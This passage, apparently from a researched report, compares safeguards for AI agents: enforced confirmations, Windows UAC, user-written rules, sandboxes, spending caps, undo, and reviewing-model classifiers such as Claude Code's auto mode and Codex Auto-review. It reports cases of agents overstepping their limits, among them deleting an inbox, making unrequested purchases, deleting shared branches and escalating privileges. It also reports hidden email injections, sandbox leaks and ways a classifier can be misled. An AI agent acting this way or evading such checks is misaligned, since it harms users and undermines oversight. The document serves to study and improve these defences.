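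With an enforced confirmation, the program that runs the commands applies the rule, using a setting stored outside the conversation, and holds back a deletion until the user approves it. The model can't delete anything without that approval, even if it has forgotten the rule, misunderstood it or followed a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws the same distinction from Yue's case and describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the program first discovers a tool, it labels what the tool can do, such as spend, send or delete. Each time the agent calls that tool, the program looks up the user's rule and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. It also asks if no rule applies, or if the labelling fails or is uncertain.

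Enforcement depends on the accuracy of those labels, which Yan's program gets from a language model. On 100 tools the model hadn't seen before, its main label for what each tool does matched the human label 90% of the time. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so errors may be rarer in ordinary use. But if the model confidently labels a deletion tool as harmless, the program will enforce the wrong rule.

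After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Text in this file effectively survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. This makes the model less likely to forget the rule, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

A stop message can also be either an instruction that the model interprets or a command that the program enforces. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw aborts when it receives the single word "stop", which she had never sent by itself. If they were right, "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the model to interpret, while "stop" would have halted the program directly. Someone whose inbox is being deleted shouldn't have to know this, so a stop button that works from a phone would be safer.

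Enforced checks also have to cover every route to an action. OpenClaw reached Yue's mail through text commands, so a prompt attached to the delete button in a mail app would never have appeared. ChatGPT's agent mode reached Gmail through its browser, where the prompts from chat mode didn't apply. The number of actions each approval covers matters too. One of OpenClaw's commands carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a single click to approve a command like that could allow hundreds of deletions.

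Users can't always tell from a settings menu whether a confirmation is enforced. Claude's "Needs approval" setting appears to be enforced, but Michael and Roesner reproduced the unapproved email draft at least three times in June and July 2026. They reported this to Anthropic on 2 July. The only way they found to prevent it was to disconnect the tool. They also classed Cowork as depending partly on the agent's best efforts to comply.

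### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Microsoft tried enforced prompts on a huge scale with User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007. About 75% of Windows computers had a single account with full administrative rights, and developers had long assumed their programs could change anything on the machine. In Vista, programs started with ordinary rights even when an administrator ran them. If a program needed to make a system-level change, such as installing software or turning off the firewall, Windows asked the user to approve it.

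In *User Account Control* (2008), Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core operating system, explains that Windows asked for the user's approval on a separate "secure desktop", where malicious software couldn't imitate the prompt to trick the user into clicking "yes". Users without administrative rights had to enter an administrator's password or other credentials, so a parent could approve or refuse what a child wanted to install.

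Fathi also published figures on how people used the feature before and after Service Pack 1, Vista's first major update:

| Measure | Early Vista | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% (Service Pack 1) |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 (August 2008) |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent prompts | 17 | 29 (Service Pack 1) |
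| Prompts that consumer administrators approved | 89% | 91% (Service Pack 1) |

The number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell by 78%. Fathi credited developers, who had updated software that requested administrative rights without needing them. This is the best evidence in UAC's favour, because a program without those rights can do less harm even if nobody reads a prompt. The fall in sessions with prompts is weaker evidence. People install more software and change more settings when a computer is new, so some of that fall probably came from computers getting older.

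The approval figures don't measure how many harmful changes users blocked. Still, Fathi was concerned that people were approving out of habit. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain specifically why they were seeing a prompt. Windows itself accounted for about 40% of all prompts. Some prompts came in pairs, with one from Internet Explorer about running a downloaded program followed immediately by another from UAC. One user objected to confirming "what I just told the computer to do", and people who delegate tasks to agents could easily make the same complaint.

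Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes the four settings that Windows 7 gave users. Windows could prompt them for every system-level change, as in Vista, or only when a program tried to make one. The third setting was the same as the second but without the secure desktop, and the fourth turned prompts off. Microsoft made the second setting the default so that people could change their own Windows settings without confirming each change.

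The new default depended on an exemption for Windows' own software. Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* explains that many Windows programs received administrative rights automatically if they carried the Windows digital signature and sat in a folder that ordinary users couldn't modify. Other programs still needed the user's approval. Microsoft also combined some prompts, including those for file operations, according to its *What's New in User Account Control*. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reported that the company expected 29% fewer prompts than in Vista, based on testing before release.

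Users had also asked to exempt programs of their choice, usually ones they ran every day. Microsoft refused. Russinovich sympathised with the users, but thought developers would stop fixing their software if they could get it onto an exemption list. Even a list that only administrators could edit wouldn't help, because an installer already gets administrative rights once and could use them to add its own program.

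Russinovich acknowledged reports that other software could gain administrative rights by exploiting the programs Microsoft had exempted from prompts. While Windows 7 was still in testing, two critics published an attack that silently turned UAC off, and Computerwoche's *Microsoft caves in, will change Windows 7 UAC* reported that Microsoft would change the design to prevent it. An agent poses a similar problem if the files it can edit include its own permission settings, so the setting that turns prompts off needs at least as much protection as the actions that require them.

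UAC is an imperfect precedent for agents. According to Russinovich, its main purpose was to get people and programs working without administrative rights, and Microsoft had given up on making it block all malicious software. The figures are therefore better evidence of how users and developers respond to frequent prompts than of how many attacks they can stop.

### When users turn prompts off

One objection to mandatory approval is that people will turn it off. Some of Vista's more expert users did, even though Fathi admitted that the setting was hard to find. A user who disables prompts after 20 pointless ones has no protection if the next request is harmful, so asking about everything could leave her worse off than asking half as often.

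Defenders can reply that the agent should ask about fewer kinds of action, and that software should enforce the prompts that remain. Microsoft did roughly this with Windows 7, and its experience suggests that some ways of reducing prompts are safer than others. Users lost no protection when developers stopped requesting rights they didn't need or when Microsoft merged two prompts about the same download, but they lost some when Microsoft set Windows to approve its own programs automatically.

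Agent developers can start with the safer ways to reduce the number of confirmation prompts. An agent that only suggests what to delete can work with read-only access to the inbox, so there is no deletion to confirm. An agent about to send the March budget can show the recipient, file and message together and ask once, instead of asking separately to open, attach and send the file.

Exempting a whole kind of action takes more care. Even archiving, which seems harmless, could bury an email that the manager needs to answer today if the agent archives hundreds. Limiting how many emails it can archive without asking would keep most of the convenience. With limits like this, the agent might ask her only about payments, messages to people outside the firm, permanent deletions and the sharing of personal data. It would not ask about drafts and files that she can easily restore.

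It is harder to decide whether she should be able to turn off these last prompts too. Fathi advised against disabling UAC but accepted that some people valued the choice. An adult has a fair claim to risk her own files, but her claim is weaker when the prompt protects her colleagues' salaries or her employer's money. In those cases, the employer could control the setting, as companies' IT departments could with UAC.

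Even with a short list, the manager may well stop reading the prompts before the week is over if she pays 50 near-identical invoices a week. She might reasonably prefer to give her agent standing permission to pay known suppliers up to a certain amount, and to be asked only about other invoices.

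## Set limits beforehand instead of asking at each step

A manager who gives her agent standing permission to pay known suppliers makes one decision instead of perhaps 50 a week. People who favour this approach argue that this decision is likely to be better, because she can make it when she has time to look through last year's invoices and ask the finance director what limit is sensible. A confirmation prompt interrupts her other work, so she mostly wants to dismiss it.

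The drawback of setting limits beforehand is that the user has to decide before she knows the details. A prompt about an invoice can show her who sent it and how much it is for, but when she writes a rule, she has to guess what kinds of invoices will arrive.

Most products combine limits set beforehand with requests for approval during the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, 14 let them write rules, and 15 asked for approval during the task.

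### Standing rules

The manager might set standing rules that apply until she changes them, such as "allow" for filing messages, "ask" for payments and "never" for permanent deletions.

The main risk is that a rule covers cases the user didn't think of. A rule that allows the agent to send messages would let it send a lunch invitation, but also the budget with the salary sheet. A rule that never allows it would stop both. She can write narrower rules based on the recipient, the amount or the file, but then she has more rules to write and update.

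Rules can also fail to block mislabelled tools. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the labelling program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user instead cut the share of prohibited tools that could run without review to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The program also classified each tool as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless use of a versatile tool from a dangerous one.

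Rules also tend to loosen over time. Wang and colleagues point out that every click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that the products they examined have no principled way to narrow it again. If the manager clicks it for a supplier in March, she may not remember in November that the agent can still pay that supplier.

### Approving a whole plan

An agent can also plan its work and ask for approval of the whole plan before it changes anything. The manager might see one page where the agent proposes to pay eight invoices, query a ninth and email Tom the party budget. Seeing the steps together can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in separate prompts. Two $300 payments to the same supplier look ordinary a day apart, but if they were on the same page, she might notice that they are for the same invoice. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject plans far more often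 than single permission requests.

Wang and colleagues argue that users can't specify every permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals come up, circumstances change and the agent has to replan. Suppose Tom's address no longer works and the agent finds another one online. The manager approved a plan to email Tom, but not at that address. If the agent asks her whenever it departs from the plan, many of the prompts come back, but if it proceeds without asking, it treats her approval as covering steps she never saw.

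The approved plan also needs to be enforced. If it exists only in the conversation, the agent may lose or fail to follow it, as Yue's agent did with her instruction. A program could instead turn the plan into a list of permitted actions, such as one payment of $300 to a named supplier, and block everything else. This works better for payments than for research, because each research step depends on what the agent has just found.

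### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent can reach. Before the agent starts, the user or her employer chooses which folders it may read or change and which internet addresses it may contact. Nobody has to judge individual actions inside those limits. The operating system, or a virtual machine that imitates a separate computer, enforces the limits whatever the model tries to do.

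Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code. The agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. If it tries to go further, the user gets a prompt. Anthropic considers both limits necessary. An agent manipulated by an attacker could send private files out if its internet access were unrestricted, or escape the sandbox and reach the internet if its file access were. In the company's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

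The agent can still do damage inside the limits. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with internet access can leak any data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can alter it. In Cowork, the company's agent, users can reduce this risk by making a folder read-only or by allowing the agent to write to it but not delete from it, though an agent that can't delete the manager's budget could presumably still fill it with wrong figures.

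A user may also approve more than she realises. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a reported weakness that could let files leave Cowork's sandbox through an approved internet service. The company concluded that approving an address gives the agent access to everything the service there can do. It also warned that an online tool's provider can change how the tool behaves after the user has approved it, so that her original decision no longer fits what the tool does.

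The boundary may have gaps too. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts text commands, but the agent's file tools and connections to other services run outside it. Other setups enclose the whole program, but even these are of limited help with the manager's emails and payments, which have to leave the sandbox to work.

### Spending caps

With a spending cap, the user sets the most an agent may spend per purchase, per day, or both. A cap is easy to enforce because the program only has to compare two numbers, and it limits how much the user can lose. But a per-purchase cap alone doesn't limit the total. If the only limit is $100 per payment, an agent could make 50 payments of $90 and spend $4,500.

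A cap also can't distinguish purchases the user wants from those she doesn't. In the simulated day in Yan's study, which didn't test caps, the user asked for a $35 ride to the airport. The agent also tried to buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, which she hadn't requested. Any per-purchase cap high enough for the ride would have allowed both extras.

The effect of a total cap of $40 would have depended on the order of the purchases, and Yan showed two orders. In one, the ride came first, which would have left $5 and blocked both extras. In the other, the agent would have bought the insurance first, had too little left for the ride, and then bought the lounge pass. It would have spent $37 on extras and left the traveller without a way to the airport.

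### Undo

Undo lets the user decide after the action. The software keeps enough information to restore the earlier state, and the user reverses whatever she didn't want. For reversible actions, Yan suggests combining undo with a short countdown in which the user can cancel before the agent acts. A countdown treats silence as approval, which is reasonable for filing a message but less so for a payment that comes up while the user is at lunch.

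Most of what agents do may be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool uses by agents running on the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made these judgments, often without knowing what happened outside the conversation, and almost half of the sample was software engineering, where people commonly keep earlier versions of their work. Even at 0.8%, an agent that used tools 500 times a day would take about four irreversible actions daily.

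Undo also helps only if the user notices a mistake in time. In the earlier worked example, an unwanted action did 40 units of harm, or 5 if the user undid it, and an interruption did 2. If she notices a share *q* of mistakes in time, the expected loss from a mistake is

*L* = 5*q* + 40(1 − *q*),

and the agent should act without asking when the probability that she wants the action is above 1 − 2/*L*. If she notices every mistake, this threshold is 0.60. It rises to 0.76 if she notices 90% of them and to 0.91 if she notices half, which is close to the 0.95 that applies when she can't undo anything.

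### How a user's wish becomes an enforced rule

Suppose the manager wants her agent never to send salary information outside the firm. She has to state this limit, the software has to turn it into a rule, and something has to apply the rule when the agent tries to send a file. Michael and Roesner classified 21 proposals by how they handle each of these steps. The proposals date from 2024 to 2026 and are eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints and one open-source program.

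| Step | Approaches among the proposals |
|---|---|
| The user states a policy | Ordinary language; a choice from fixed options; private or public labels on data; rules with a set structure; program code; or no statement at all |
| The system derives a rule | A model predicts it from the user's request or context; a model translates the user's policy; fixed code translates it; or the user's policy is already the rule |
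| The system enforces the rule | The agent complies as best it can; outside tool providers check; a second model judges; a model writes the checking code; fixed code checks; or the user decides each time |

If the manager typed her policy as a sentence, a model would probably have to translate it. She could instead label the salary file "private", and fixed code could stop the agent from attaching it to an outside email. The code would reach the same decision every time, but it might miss salaries the agent had copied into an unlabelled message. A second model might recognise them, though it could also misjudge the message, or an attacker could mislead it.

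Michael and Roesner identify three main aims in these proposals. Twelve try to keep the effort for users low. Six of these accept ordinary language, and the others predict what the user would want. Eleven use formal specifications, which state rules in a precise notation, such as logic, so that software can check that they are well formed. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, without relying on a model's judgment. Michael and Roesner count three systems that ask the user in this last group, although the user's answers may be less predictable than the software's behavior.

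Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the proposals fully achieves all three aims, since any two are hard to combine with the third. A sentence such as "be careful with salary data" takes little effort to write, but a user or a model has to fill in the details before fixed code can enforce it. A model may get them wrong. Wang and colleagues cite the AgentSpec system, whose model-written rules covered only about 71% of the necessary restrictions. If the user fills in the details, the effort is no longer low.

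In Michael and Roesner's view, two systems came closest. PRUDENTIA has formal specifications and deterministic enforcement, but it prompts the user about overriding its defaults on every request. AC4A accepts ordinary language or choices from a list, but its developers don't define the formal system that their description implies. It also relies on outside tool providers to write the code that does the checking, and they may use AI in that code.

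However, Michael and Roesner themselves list a system called FORGE under all three aims and don't explain why it falls short, so one system may meet all three. They believe the aims are compatible in any case, since several proposals already achieve two.

Users also need to be able to change or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow this, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally do better.

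### Yan's comparison of three designs

In August 2026, Yan tested whether rules written in advance protect people better than prompts. In the study, 113 adults in the United States who didn't work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them, such as booking the airport ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. In these seven, the assistant tried to phone the airport, buy insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

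One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a reviewing model sorted the actions beforehand into those that could run automatically and those that needed the user's approval. It sent all seven overreach actions and three required ones to the user, and blocked none. Before the day began, the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

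| Measure | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Approval rate when prompted about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the order of actions and differences between them, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed most of the required actions.

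Setting rules beforehand reduced the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving each action. It didn't reliably save time, because participants had to spend time setting the rules. Over weeks of use, the time saved by having fewer prompts could grow while the setup time stayed the same.

Most of the rules decided nothing in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Sixteen of the 35 chose "ask" for all four categories. The seven overreach actions came up 245 times in this group, and the rules handled them as follows:

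| Rule | Overreach actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | Users approved 133 and denied 66 |
| Allow | 15 | All ran automatically |
| Never | 31 | The program blocked all of them |

Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 did so because someone clicked to approve them. Some of these people had changed their minds. Before the task, Yan had asked participants how the assistant should handle similar situations. When the "ask" rules later led to prompts for 56 actions that participants had said the assistant should never take, they approved 24.

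People with "ask" rules may have approved more partly because those who objected most had already chosen "never" and didn't see the prompts. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the 39.6% includes everything that the "never" rules stopped. The difference also remained without the call to the airport, an innocuous request that almost everyone allowed. The approval rates for overreach were then 32% for people who were asked about every action and 61% for those with rules. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, but having written rules may have made them feel that the remaining requests were safer.

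Overreach is also sometimes welcome. Someone offered insurance for $12 may consider it, decide she wants it, and approve it. Yan's blocking rates therefore measure how well each design kept the agent to its original task, which is only part of protecting the user.

The study has other limits. Nothing real was at stake, and participants spent about 11 minutes on it. A single author designed it and classified the actions. Yan at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more only for the rules group because it was smaller. Among the 94 people in the initial sample, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 points with per-action approval and 19.0 with automated review, but only 16 had written rules. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of writing rules.

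### The case for narrower rules

Defenders of advance limits can reply that Yan mostly tested people who declined to set any. Only 26 of the 140 rules decided anything before the day began. The other 114 left the decision to a prompt, which advance limits are meant to avoid.

The categories were also coarse. Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride a participant had asked for, while choosing "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass as well. Yan's counts imply that five participants allowed all deletions. This would have let the assistant delete the promotional email and duplicate itinerary as intended, but it also meant that the assistant permanently deleted an old work timesheet without asking. Allowing only deletions to the trash would have prevented this.

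Still, a firm choice could have helped in one category, access to private information. Both attempts at such access were overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it. If everyone had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 133 of the 245 overreach actions (54.3%), about the same as with automated review, without losing any required ones. But participants couldn't have known this, and someone who expects her assistant to check her bank balance one day has a good reason not to choose "never".

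The reply is a stronger argument for a better interface than for the one Yan tested. Yan proposes showing people examples of what each rule would cover and suggesting narrower rules based on their decisions. For instance, after the manager approves several messages to Tom, the agent could offer to stop asking about messages to Tom but keep asking about new recipients. It is still unclear whether people would consider such offers more carefully than they considered the prompts.

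### Broad permissions in Claude Code

Programmers who use Claude Code are much more willing to decide in advance, but they often give the agent very broad permissions. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the tool's text-based version had written at least one rule that allowed commands to run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python. In practice, a rule that allows Python permits almost anything, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

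Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly half of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands. In the second, about a quarter had.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. These figures come from a post that promotes automated review as a replacement for prompts, so the company had a reason to highlight them. They still count against the idea that people consent more thoughtfully in advance. A user who clicks "don't ask again" sets a standing rule, but does so in the middle of a task and probably out of irritation with the prompt.

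Software can ignore the broadest permission rules. When its automated review is on, Claude Code suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because those commands would otherwise skip the review. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### From approving steps to watching and interrupting

Some users stop approving steps but continue to supervise. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops.

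Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that people need to be in a position to intervene, but that regulators shouldn't require them to approve every action. The Decoder's account of the study placed more emphasis on how small the increase in interruptions was.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Users who have turned prompts off can't click "Deny" and have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so some interruptions may simply replace denials. People also interrupt for many reasons, and a model that classified the interruptions attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance.

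Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. But in its later account of how it contains its agents, the company warned that users watching an agent need enough technical knowledge and attention to notice when it goes off track, and that this gets harder as the commands become more complicated or several agents work at once.

Watching also takes time. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch an agent for that long. Even a user who does watch can only interrupt unfinished work. The manager could stop an agent halfway through a badly organised report and lose little, but a payment to the wrong supplier might go through before she had read the name.

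## Let another model review the action

The manager may be too slow to read the name on a payment before it goes through, but software can hold the payment while another model reviews it. Supporters argue that most approvals are routine, so a model should handle them and ask the user only when necessary.

A reviewing model is more flexible than a standing rule, but its decisions are less predictable. A rule that lets the agent pay known suppliers also lets it pay the same invoice twice, whereas a model could compare the payment with earlier ones and with what the manager asked for.

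### The rollout of auto mode

Claude Code has had a reviewing model since March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team plan customers and as a safer alternative to turning off permission checks. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

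On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps would get the same change the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Scripted sessions and a configuration that meets American health privacy rules still started in manual approval mode.

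The October change made auto mode available to people whose work is more like the manager's, but Anthropic's published evidence comes from Claude Code, where mistakes are often easier to undo than a sent email.

### One command from start to finish

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches, on their own computers and on a server they share with colleagues. Anthropic describes a user who told Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to stop commands like this.

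Claude Code first checks each action against fixed allow rules. Tools that only read or search files run without review, and so do narrow kinds of command the user has already allowed. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the programmer can inspect them later. A command that deletes branches from a server matches none of these rules.

Claude Code therefore sends the command to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier first runs a quick check that outputs only whether to block the command, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. The earlier command, which only listed the branches, would presumably have passed this check and run at once.

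If the filter flags the command, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second review takes more time and computing, so Anthropic uses it only for flagged actions.

If the classifier still blocks the deletion, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent may delete only the branches on the programmer's own computer, or ask him which ones he meant. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking him for approvals. If nobody can answer, it ends the process instead. The reviewer in Yan's study, by contrast, sent doubtful actions straight to the user.

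### Reading a request as authorization

The classifier should refuse the clean-up, even though the programmer asked for one, because Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The programmer didn't say which branches to delete, the deletion was irreversible, and he may have meant only the branches on his own computer. Similarly, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. "Cancel my job" doesn't authorize the agent to cancel the job with the most similar name, since that job might belong to someone else.

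The classifier can also compare the scope of an action with that of the request. Anthropic reports a case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude Code tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic was concerned that an agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught less overreach when it also received the explanations and results. It caught the most when it received only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

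*Intent Contracts* (2026) points out that leaving out the explanations also hides the agent's stated reason for an action. The classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up which job belongs to the programmer or guessed. Anthropic accepted that drawback but has since given the classifier some more facts, such as whether a project has unsaved changes that a command might discard.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorized. Claude Code therefore also runs the classifier at the handoff, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

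### What the March error rates measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code and on 52 real cases of overreach, which it calls "overeager" actions:

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by slower reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some actions that the filter had correctly stopped. Overall, the system caught 83% of overreaching actions.

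If overreach is rare, most refusals will be mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overreach. The classifier would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. This would be annoying if every refusal interrupted the programmer, but the agent usually tries another approach.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

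In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. For instance, one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project), and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite the project's history on a shared server. The classifier identified the force-push but treated the general request as permission for it. The classifier could also give too much weight to the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

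People also find it hard to judge what a request authorizes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks were authorized. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. Agreement between people and a model judge was higher in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), reaching 97% in one sample, but the model could still read an authorization more broadly than a person did.

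If careful readers can't agree on what a request permits, a more capable reviewer may not be able to tell either. The agent should then ask the programmer what he meant, since he could settle the question by saying "only the ones on my laptop".

### The comparison of flagged sessions

In August, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with manual approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the actions in each session were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm (7 or more on the scale described earlier) from actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

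This wasn't a randomized experiment, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, programmers who work on live databases might prefer to approve each step, and their sessions could contain more serious harm no matter who reviewed the actions. Some harmful actions in the manual group may also have run without a prompt, because many users had written broad allow rules. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, which could explain part of its advantage.

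The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If, for example, it flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions out of 10,000 each, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse. The rates across all sessions may well favour auto mode, but the published percentages can't establish this.

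All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Anthropic also ran the trial with 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. It commissioned outside firms to test auto mode too, but they studied deliberate attacks. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

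### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used 128 software maintenance requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, extent or risk of the action was not. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found a miss rate as high as 81%, and that 36.8% of actions were outside the classifier's scope.

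Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so a high miss rate on them doesn't show how often auto mode fails in everyday use. It does fit Anthropic's finding that the classifier is weakest at judging whether the user's words authorize an action.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 682 programming tasks that could each cause a particular kind of harm. In auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no reviewer. But the agent in auto mode also safely completed fewer tasks (44.0% compared with 57.4%). The agent without a reviewer wasn't running in Claude Code, so other differences between the programs may have affected both results.

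Auto mode did much worse on a second set of 102 tasks, in which the harm came from a program the user had asked the agent to run. Of these tasks, 62.7% ended in harm. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. In many projects, "make clean" deletes temporary files, but a separate file determines what it deletes, and that file could also list the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated environment and checks what changed. With this reviewer in place of Anthropic's classifier in Claude Code, only 6.9% of these tasks ended in harm.

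The researchers were promoting a rival system, and they ran auto mode with models from companies other than Anthropic as both agent and classifier. Their results are therefore better evidence of the limits of judging a command by its text than of how Anthropic's own version performs.

### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for its programming agent, Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex works inside a sandbox and a second model reviews its requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals, the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, users would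 have had to review all 720 requests.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives more detail on the design, which differs from Anthropic's in several ways:

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that reach the reviewer | Commands and other actions not covered by allow rules | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other actions that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
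| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code returns to manual approval | Codex stops the turn |

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, can use tool results to check where a job number came from, and it can look up missing context. But it also reads the agent's account of what it is doing, which Anthropic chose not to show its reviewer. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreach cases and Anthropic's reviewer caught 83%, but these results don't show which choice is better because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

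OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks requests users would allow, but an approval rate gives little information about how often the reviewer catches actions it should block.

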